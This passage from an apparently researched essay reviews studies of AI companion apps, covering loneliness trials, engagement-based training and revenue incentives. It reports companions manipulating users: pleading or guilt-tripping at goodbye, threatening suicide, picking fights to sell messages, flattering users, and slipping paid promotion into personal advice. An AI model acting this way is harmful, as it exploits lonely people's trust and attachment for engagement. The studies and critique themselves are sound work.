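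| Who controls the companion? | The company, but a companion the user owned could still spoil attitudes | The company, which can take away a product but not a friend | The company, though users should have more say over the terms | The company, so attached users will accept terms they once would have refused |
| Would harm remain if the product were free? | Partly; the effect of paying would go, but the habit of undemanding company would stay | Yes; mistaken beliefs and lost time don't depend on the price | Yes, if the product itself is harmful | Yes, if the company profits in another way or the user can't understand the product |

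## Whether AI companions replace human company

Studies of AI companions seem to contradict one another partly because some researchers measured loneliness after 15 minutes and others after 12 months, and because they compared the companion with different things. For example, a student who has no friends at her new university may feel better after talking to a companion every evening than if she had done nothing, but no better than if she had texted a classmate. If she stops texting classmates altogether, she may be lonelier in a year. The researchers also studied different users, few of whom seem to have been severely lonely.

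Satz's case for permitting companion apps depends on how much company they add and how much they displace. An app displaces company when users give it time or attention they would otherwise have given to other people. To detect this, researchers have to know what users would have done without the app. The best way to find out is to randomly assign some people to use the app and others to do something else.

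### Relief within minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from April 2023 in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. The companion ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than today's models. Loneliness fell by 0.25 standard deviations among people who talked to the companion and by 0.24 among those who talked to a person. It didn't change significantly among the YouTube users, and it rose by 0.15 among those who did nothing. People also underestimated how much the companion would help.

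The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the companion and 46 to a person. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension question that seems to have been confusing. The results held when they included these people. The human partner was a stranger from the same recruitment website, so the experiment shows that a companion can match a short chat with a stranger, but not that it can match a friend.

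In another experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week while a control group did not. The companion reduced loneliness throughout the week. However, 23% of the companion group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, probably because their daily sessions took about 20 minutes and the control group's took less than two. De Freitas's later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that people felt less lonely after each conversation, but the relief did not build up over the week.

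### A chatbot or a fellow student

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues at the university. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" named Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely.

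Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam, about as many as with a peer, and reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in a journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. But the students expressed far less empathy toward Sam than toward each other, and Li suspects that they missed the chance to support somebody. This fits Lott and Hasselberger's argument that users can't make a companion's life go better.

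The experiment doesn't establish that this is the reason, because a fellow student can also offer other things, such as an invitation to a study group. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in person before texting, which may have helped them trust each other. De Freitas's review adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they had plenty of other people to meet. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, accepts that AI companions could be valuable to more isolated people.

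An ordinary classmate reduced loneliness more than writing a sentence a day in a journal did, but Sam did not. The result also doesn't mean that Sam made anyone lonelier.

AI did better in another trial with students. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. Some of this benefit might have come from having a daily routine or expecting to feel better. Li's journal group helps rule out those explanations in her study. But a companion designed to improve well-being may also do more good than one designed to be a caring friend.

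### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned participants to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that includes satisfaction with friends and a sense of belonging. They also did not differ in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

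This is evidence against large effects, but it doesn't rule out small ones. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, which is close to a medium effect.

Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect after one week and after two, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of what we'd expect if Replika were replacing human company. But the scale measures whether people want support, company or someone to talk to "right now." Someone who agrees may be planning to call a friend, or may just feel lonely.

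Users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to think it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores weren't significantly different. People may not be good judges of how a companion affects their social lives.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI jointly ran a larger trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Across all nine combinations, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less, with a regression coefficient of -0.02 for each. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot establish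 whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers suggest that holidays or the season might have caused them.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier (0.03), socialized less (-0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10), even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting level. These are correlations, even though they come from a randomized trial, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Some people might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer because their friends were away that month. Guingrich and Graziano also note that the associations were small.

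The randomized comparisons don't favor either side. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent on ChatGPT. People who used either of the study's two voices were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, although these advantages faded among people who talked for longer.

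### Wanting more and liking it less

People can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it much, as some gamblers do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI that seeks a relationship with its user. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern that can be added to an AI model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. Adding the vector made Llama-3.1-70B joke, express feelings, claim experiences and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers made five versions of the model and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

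In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also felt less understood over the weeks, and they became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. After the four weeks, people who had used relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship.

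People who had used the warmer versions were no healthier than those who had used the distant ones. Their emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations, and their social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, differed by a nonsignificant 0.04 (confidence interval -0.02 to 0.10). At this dose, then, a warmer manner probably neither helped nor harmed people's social lives much. Since both groups used AI, the comparison doesn't show how people would have fared without it.

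Talking about feelings didn't help either. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also ran a trial in which 1,506 other people had only one conversation. Compared with them, only the people who discussed policy had improved. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, but it suggests that emotional conversations may have taken time people could have spent on something better for them.

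Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person's ratings had changed. In 23% of people, wanting had grown while liking had fallen, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, and one more for every 11 when the relationship-seeking versions also discussed emotional topics.

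It is too early to call these people dependent. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and people are often sad when a vacation ends too. Dependent users find the AI hard to give up and are less able to manage without it, which the trial didn't test. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app after the study, compared with 62% of the word-game players. Evidently, people who want more AI companionship in principle don't always keep using a particular companion.

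| Experiment | People | Length | Daily use | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 after exclusions | One session | 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or nothing | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | 8 to 10 messages | A fellow student or a journal | No better than a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 3 weeks | At least 10 minutes | Word games | No significant difference |
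| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | About 5 minutes on average | Other versions of ChatGPT | Fell slightly overall, for unknown reasons |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 5 to 10 minutes on weekdays | A more distant version of the same AI | No significant difference in social health |

People who choose to use AI for company often use it for far more than ten minutes a day. In a survey analyzed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026), such users reported an average of about 5.5 hours a week, or 47 minutes a day. Ten minutes a day is unlikely to displace much of anyone's social life, so the longer trials are weak evidence of how companions affect people who talk to one for an hour every night.

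### A year of ordinary use

Researchers have had to study longer and heavier use in people who chose it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When people felt more emotionally isolated, they later used chatbots more for company, and they also felt more isolated four months after using chatbots more in this way. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

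The result depends on the measure of loneliness. Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

Because Folk and Dunn surveyed the same people repeatedly, they could see whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. But another event might have caused both changes. A divorced man might turn to a chatbot in March and be lonelier by July because his friends have sided with his wife. Folk therefore avoids calling the pattern a "spiral", and he and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

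Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users directly about time spent with other people. In *Living with AI Companions*, they report surveying 1,182 users and then 439 of the same people about a year later. Heavier chatbot users at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, with a standardized association of -0.17. People who spent more time with others had higher well-being, with an association of about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

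-0.17 × 0.14 ≈ -0.02

If one user is a standard deviation above another in intensity of chatbot use, the model predicts that her well-being will be about 0.02 standard deviations lower because she sees people less, which is a very small difference. The researchers got similar results for companionship use and for how much users disclosed about themselves.

They also estimated a direct effect, meaning any association between chatbot use and well-being that in-person contact doesn't explain. It was not statistically significant, and they conclude that reduced contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being. That conclusion seems too strong, because a nonsignificant estimate doesn't show that the effect is zero, and the direct estimates were -0.05 to -0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect ones. If the point estimates are right, reduced contact accounts for less than a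 third of the total association.

The more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up, in the same survey that measured current chatbot use and well-being. They therefore can't tell whether heavy users had lost contact during the year or had never had much. A man who works nights, rarely sees anyone and turns to Character.AI for company would look the same in these data as a man who used to see his friends every week and now stays home with Character.AI. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to ask about contact at the start as well.

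The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment website. The people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, and had lower well-being, than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they can't know whether the missing heavy users were doing unusually well or badly.

The 439 people who returned provide some evidence about dependence. About a quarter of them (108) had stopped using chatbots by the follow-up, so many users can quit. The 331 who continued often became more attached, and the number of them who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

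### How relief and displacement can both happen

An AI companion could make a woman less lonely every evening and still leave her lonelier after a year. Suppose she talks to one for half an hour a night and feels better each time. After a few months she stops calling her sister on Wednesdays because she no longer feels much need to. A researcher who measured her mood before and after each conversation would correctly find that the companion helped, but would miss the harm without also tracking how often she called her sister.

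Loneliness pushes people to look for company, so an AI companion that makes loneliness less unpleasant may also make them less likely to look. Time with people can also lead to more time with people, as it did for the third of participants in Li's human group who exchanged contact information at the end. De Freitas's week-long experiment suggests that relief from a companion doesn't build up in the same way. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn thinks a starving person with nothing else should eat the chips, but that they shouldn't replace better food.

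Some companions act hurt or needy when a user tries to leave. De Freitas suggests that a user who feels responsible for such a companion might also give it care that would otherwise have gone to a friend. If De Freitas is right, users who feel guilty about leaving should withdraw the most from other people, but nobody seems to have tested this yet.

No study has followed the same people over time to see whether nightly relief from loneliness leads to less contact with others. The evidence for relief comes mainly from short experiments, while the evidence for growing isolation comes mainly from studies of people who chose to use chatbots. AI can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practiced it with AI were more likely to have it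 than those who used AI for something unrelated. The woman in the example might call her sister more often if she used her companion to work out how to apologize.

### Who benefits

Sahandi and Banks analyzed a survey of 467 people in the United States and Britain who used AI for social purposes, three-quarters of them with a general assistant such as ChatGPT. They grouped people with similar answers and found five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI mostly as a useful object to people who felt intimately bonded to it. Users could be deeply attached without believing that the AI had a mind, and the most attached users still valued it as a practical tool.

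The more bonded groups felt much more cared for and close to someone, but they were about as lonely as the others. Sahandi and Banks infer that AI may satisfy an immediate need to feel connected without resolving wider loneliness. That fits the experiments, but the data come from a single survey and allow another explanation. If the loneliest people form the strongest bonds, and those bonds relieve some of their loneliness, all five groups could end up about equally lonely.

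Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that how much people used them didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were more informative. They identified seven groups of users, including one they called "fulfilled dependent". If that label is accurate, people can be dependent on a chatbot and still be happy.

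Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few friends who rely on companions for emotional support. But people may seek that support because their well-being is already low, so the companions may not be the cause. Fang and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence because they assigned topics at random. Among people who already socialized little, those assigned personal topics ended up socializing slightly less than those who chose their own. Guingrich and Graziano, however, found that the 31 more vulnerable people in their Replika group didn't report larger effects on their relationships than the other 47.

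The people most likely to benefit are probably those who have other people to talk to and use a companion for a limited purpose, such as getting through a bad evening or preparing for a hard conversation. There is less reason to be confident about people who have nobody, and the argument that companions can help without displacing human company rests largely on them. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Averages may also hide rare but very important cases. De Freitas's review cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped keep them from suicide. These reports can't show what would have happened without Replika, but if even a few are right, an average effect near zero would leave out the lives the app helped save.

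### A trial that could decide the question

Researchers could learn much more from a randomized trial that lasted at least a year. They would recruit people who wanted to try a companion, including many who were severely lonely, and give some of them a subscription immediately while others waited. Participants would use the companion as much as they liked. A third group would text a human peer, as Li's students did, because a companion might be better than nothing but worse than simply introducing people to each other.

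The researchers would measure human contact before anyone started and every month afterward. Participants could share records of their calls and messages, since they are unlikely to remember a year of contact accurately. Each participant could also name a friend or relative for the researchers to survey, because friends and relatives lose company too when a participant stops calling them. None of the studies described here surveyed them.

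The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If researchers kept only 37% of participants for the year, as Zhang and colleagues did, they would have to start with more than 4,200 in each group. They would also have to record which chatbots the waiting group used, because anyone can use a free one.

If contact fell in the companion group and loneliness then rose, displacement would be the likely explanation. If this happened only to people who had friends at the start, while people with nobody became less lonely, there would be a good case for offering companions to isolated people and discouraging heavy use by others. If contact held steady in every group, critics would have to look for a harm other than displacement. At the end of the study, the researchers could test for dependence by asking a random half of the companion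 users to stop for a month, with support for anyone who grieved, and checking whether they spent the time with other people.

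## How the way a companion earns money affects its character

Companies train a chatbot on something they can measure within days, such as ratings, the length of conversations or how many users come back, because they can't train it on next year's revenue. Or they release whichever version raises that number most. Either way, a trait that raises the number will spread even if nobody at the company asked for it. If users talk longer to characters that seem hurt when the user leaves, later characters will probably seem hurt more often. The way a company charges affects which number it watches, and so may affect the companion's character.

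### Training on engagement

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, described this process openly in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model that was small even then, and trained it further on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a second, much smaller model to predict how a user would react to a given reply. For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app sent the one with the best predicted reaction. The chatbot itself stayed the same, but users stopped seeing many of the replies that tended to end conversations.

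The researchers tried three versions of the second model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. They tested each version on new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot with no selection.

| What the second model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
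|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking made conversations almost a quarter longer. Choosing replies that people didn't reject hardly lengthened conversations, but it seems to have raised retention about twice as much, though each retention figure has an error of about 4.5 points. A company that earns money by the hour would therefore prefer the first model, and one that depends on renewals would prefer the second. Neither conversation length nor retention measures whether people benefited from staying.

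Ratings were a poor guide to what would lengthen conversations. Users gave four stars, the top score, to 84% of the messages they rated, and a model trained to predict top scores had no clear effect on conversation length. Models trained to avoid the lowest scores did lengthen conversations, by about 9%.

Meta has since done something similar on a much larger scale for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) gives the goal as improving "user engagement breadth and depth." Breadth is how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much they use them if they use them at all. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new models and tested each one for a week against the model it was replacing. Seven did better, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

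Unlike Chai, Meta changed the model itself. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained the model to produce replies like the ones ranked highest. It also selected training examples by predicting whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

From the first version to the fifteenth, the share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Characters also began sending unrequested pictures, which helped raise breadth by another 2.1%. Many users will be glad to hear fewer lectures, but the same change in tone could come from characters no longer giving useful advice, such as to go to bed or apologize to someone. The paper doesn't distinguish between fewer lectures and less useful advice, and it doesn't test whether the change in tone caused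 the rise in engagement.

The twelfth version of one of Meta's models was worse than its predecessor, even though the model that predicted annotators' preferences strongly favored it. People who used the twelfth version at all used it 2.9% less than they had used the previous one, and it produced far too many emojis. Meta changed its guidelines and training data, and the next versions recovered. The company caught the problem partly because engagement fell. Under the same system, a trait that raised engagement but left users lonelier would have counted as an improvement.

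OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the update flattered people. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including thumbs-up ratings. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing language models for well-being, such failures are predictable. If the people who give feedback reward affirmation, a model can learn to treat comfort and agreement as the same thing. A man convinced his coworkers are plotting against him may need comfort, but agreeing with him could do him serious harm.

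The problem continued after that withdrawal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The flattery also made people trust the models more, which gives developers little commercial reason to remove it. Recognizing flattery may not protect people much. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who could describe the pattern still felt drawn to it.

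Warmth isn't always flattery, though. A good friend might tell you that anyone would have been furious and still think you should apologize. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that, among replies to requests for moral advice, those that scored higher for social sycophancy also scored higher for receptiveness, a way of talking that helps people who disagree. A company that trained its models to score lower on a sycophancy test might therefore make them worse listeners.

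### Four hours or seven

An invented example shows why the method of payment might matter. Suppose a woman who spends h hours a week with a companion gets a benefit of 8h − h². The first few hours do her good, but later ones cut into her sleep and time with friends. Her benefit peaks at 16, when she spends four hours a week. Her outside option, life without the product, is worth 6.

A company that charges a flat fee can charge her at most the difference between her benefit and 6. That difference is largest at four hours:

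16 − 6 = 10

This company does best by offering her the four hours that are best for her. Now suppose that advertisers pay the company for every hour she spends. It wants as many hours as possible, but it will lose her if her benefit falls below 6. The limit is where the two are equal:

8h − h² = 6, so h = 4 + √10 ≈ 7.2

At 7.2 hours she is no better off than if she had never installed the app, because the last 3.2 hours have undone everything she gained from the first four. The company has earned money from all 7.2 hours.

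If the woman could choose her own hours, she would stop at four under either plan, because the fifth hour makes her worse off. The company that sells advertising has to make it hard for her to stop at four unless she gives up the companion altogether. It could end each conversation on a cliffhanger, reward her for logging in every day, or have the companion object when she says good night.

How long the company can keep her also depends on how much she would value life without the companion. If that life were worth 12 to her, the company could keep her for only six hours, but if it were worth nothing, perhaps because her friends had moved away, the company could keep her for eight. The loneliest customers are therefore the most profitable, which fits Muldoon and Parke's engagement-wellbeing paradox.

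The flat-fee company in this example also gains when the woman's life gets emptier, because it could charge her up to 16 instead of 10 when she has no friends. If it charges the full 16, she ends up no better off than without the companion, although the company has at least produced something worth the money. The example also assumes that she knows what the companion does for her, but she decides whether to renew based on what she believes it does. A companion that comforts her every night and leaves her lonelier after a year might seem worth 16 to her for most of that year.

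Companies often combine several ways of charging. Charging per message gives the seller a reason to prolong a conversation, much as advertising does, except that the user can see what each additional message costs her.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company knows they are about to leave and has one more chance to reply.

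To find out how companions use that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the companions' last replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

| App | Carried advertisements | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
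|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 118 |
| Talkie | Yes | 114 |
| Replika | No | 62 |
| Character.AI | No | 53 |
| Chai | Yes | 27 |
| Flourish | No | 0 |

In the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The most common suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others suggested that the companion would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss, and 50 described the character physically holding the user back or refusing to let them leave. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation that sold no premium features in the app at the time.

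If advertising makes companies want longer conversations, the apps with advertisements should be more manipulative. On average they were, with 43% of their replies manipulative, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI. But Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published its method of selecting replies that keep people talking. Five apps are too few to show much about the effect of advertising. The apps also differ in their characters, and a vampire character will probably react worse to a goodbye than a wellness coach will.

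The researchers don't know whether anyone designed these replies. They might come from training on engagement or from a developer's instructions, or the model might have picked them up by itself. Novels and screenplays are full of lovers who try to stop someone from leaving, and Chai trained its chatbot on novels. A company could still measure how often its characters do this and stop it.

The replies keep people chatting, at least for a minute or two. In an experiment, 1,161 people each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave or keep chatting. Those who got a polite goodbye stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who got a reply about wanting "to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The four other tactics also worked, but less well. For example, people stayed for 42 seconds when the reply said that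 the chatbot existed only for them.

In a second experiment, people who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. People mostly answered the angrier replies in the first experiment with short protests. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, but some pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

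The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation itself, because it compared lines like "one more thing" with a polite goodbye, which closes the conversation. A harmless question about tomorrow's weather would also invite an answer, and a fairer comparison would have included one. The effect is also small in absolute terms. If the trick added 82 seconds every night, it would add up to about eight hours a year, and it would presumably stop working long before the year ended. Adding three hours a week, as in the invented example, would require much stronger methods or a user who cared much more about the companion than these people cared about Jessie.

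### Buttons, notifications and arguments

A company's intentions are easier to infer from its app's buttons than from its chatbot's replies, because someone designed the buttons. Rauh and colleagues recorded their use of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025 and counted 276 dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Of these, 87 concerned the information users were given, 100 concerned the choices they were offered, and 89 fitted neither group. More than half of the patterns concerning choices presented the options unequally, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X.

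Replika had the most dark patterns in the first two groups combined, with 50, and Paradot the fewest, with 31. These counts are a rough guide, since an app with more screens has more places to put a dark pattern. Two researchers independently checked most of the recordings and rarely disagreed. Their disagreements were most often over unusual cases, such as whether a character's gratitude for a purchase counts as manipulation or politeness.

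Many of the designs reward people for coming back. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, and Linky puts this reward on the subscription page, so anyone who collects it also sees the prices. Linky and Paradot also reward users for turning on notifications. Linky then sends dozens of messages a day, most of them suggestive, and users have to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

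The researchers also told each character that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said that it would miss the user. The characters on Linky and Replika asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's character made the user feel slightly guilty but walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. These are single replies, so another attempt might have gone differently. Still, it is odd for a product to express sadness when a customer wants to cancel a subscription.

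Users who have been attached to a companion for months describe worse experiences. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to leave a possessive character, it threatened to kill itself. Another woman, who had a boyfriend, got phone notifications from her companion asking why she was with another person. A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid kept going back because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive.

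One woman's account links this behavior directly to revenue. Her companion would get angry during arguments and block her, and she had to win him back. The app limited her free messages each day, and she used them up quickly when they were fighting, so she had to pay to make up with him. A company may end up with a quarrelsome companion without planning to, if it keeps the versions that sell the most messages and users buy more messages during arguments.

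Other cases seem to have little to do with revenue. Another user had based the character that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have been part of the role. The researchers also recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, who may have had more dramatic experiences than most. Sixteen interviews are enough to establish that companions do these things, but too few to estimate how often.

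### Holding users through guilt

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas suggests that AI companions hold people partly by seeming to need comfort themselves, whereas most accounts of attachment to them concentrate on the comfort that users get. People have a strong urge to look after anyone who appears distressed, so a user who deletes a needy companion loses a source of comfort and also feels that she is abandoning somebody. One woman in the interview study believed that her companion could feel alive only while she was talking to him, which would make it hard to leave.

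The experiments with Jessie don't support this idea so far. Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed, including the people whom Jessie begged not to go. But those people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, which may be too short a time to feel guilty about leaving. De Freitas predicts that needy replies will hold people longer as their attachment grows. To test this, researchers could give some people a companion that remembers them and confides in them, and others a more forgetful one. After a month, both kinds would plead with people to stay when they said goodbye. The researchers would have to tell everyone afterward that the distress was scripted, which might upset some participants.

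If De Freitas is right that this works best on kind people, it is one of the more objectionable ways to keep a customer. On Lott and Hasselberger's view, the kindness is also wasted, because the companion has no life for it to improve.

### Advertising inside the conversation

HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever a user opens a chat, which is annoying but can't be mistaken for part of the conversation. If a woman told her companion that she hadn't slept for a week and it recommended a brand of herbal tea because the manufacturer had paid for it, she could mistake the advertisement for ordinary advice. PPC Land reported that firms already match advertisements inside companion chats to what the user is discussing.

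In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), the legal scholar Mauricio Figueroa argues for prohibiting undisclosed promotion in conversations that users take to be personal. When a friend recommends a tea, her advice is worth something because she gains nothing from it. Paid advice that sounds the same exploits the trust that earlier conversations built up. Figueroa accepts that the loss from any single advertisement will look trivial, and that the whole subject seems minor beside stories of suicide and self-harm. But he worries about what happens when millions of people can no longer tell when their companion is selling to them, perhaps even on plans they pay for.

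A label would address the deception, but the company's incentive would remain. If advertisers pay more to reach people who have just mentioned their insomnia or divorce, the company has a reason to prefer companions that bring up these subjects. No study described here has tested whether advertising changes companions in this way.

Too much advertising can also cost a company money. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model an AI service that decides, each time a free user asks something, whether to attach an advertisement. Advertisements earn money now but make people more likely to leave, while answers without them build up use and eventually sell subscriptions. In slightly simplified symbols, the company should show an advertisement only if

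p × R > β × (F − A)

Here p is the chance that the user reads the answer, and R is what the advertisement then earns. F is what the company can expect to earn from this user in the future without the advertisement, A is what it can expect with it, and β discounts future earnings. If an advertisement brings in two cents today and costs three cents in lost future business, the company should leave it out. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, heavy advertising raised revenue at first but shrank the number of users, and dropping the advertisements later didn't fully repair the damage. Competition made advertising less attractive, because annoyed users could go elsewhere.

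This is encouraging for general assistants, which the model describes, and less so for companions. In the model, a company shows more advertisements to people who don't mind them much and to people who have no good alternative. An attached user may put up with a lot to keep talking to her companion, and no competitor can offer her the same one. The model also assumes that advertisements drive people away, so it can't be evidence that they do. In practice, OpenAI and Google have put advertisements in their AI products, while Anthropic has kept its own free of them.

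### Reputation, lawsuits and renewals

A company with a reputation for clingy chatbots might lose customers. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye on an imaginary app and asked whether they would consider leaving it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the companion begged, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. After "one more thing", the most effective tactic in the earlier experiments, it was 43, which was not measurably different from the neutral reply. These people were only imagining how they would react, but if real customers react similarly, concern for reputation will stop companies from using crude manipulation without discouraging the subtle kind.

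Lawsuits could make some of this behavior expensive. A Florida mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, and Figueroa notes that the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026. Because they settled before a final ruling, the case didn't establish what a company owes to users who become attached to its characters. The threat of another lawsuit gives companies a reason to prevent suicide threats and encouragement of self-harm. It probably does little to stop a companion from keeping people up an extra half hour, since nobody is likely to sue over that.

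Subscriptions are a more promising restraint, because people can stop paying for something that disappoints them. Chai's results support this to some extent, since replies that users were happy to accept kept more people than replies that only prolonged conversations. But people may keep paying for a companion that serves them badly. They trust a flattering model more, so they may well renew their subscription to it. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people can come to want an AI system more while liking it less, which could also keep them subscribed.

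### What developers have promised

Some developers have written rules against encouraging compulsive use. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026, which it uses to train its Claude models, that asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but it should also show that it cares whether that person has others to turn to.

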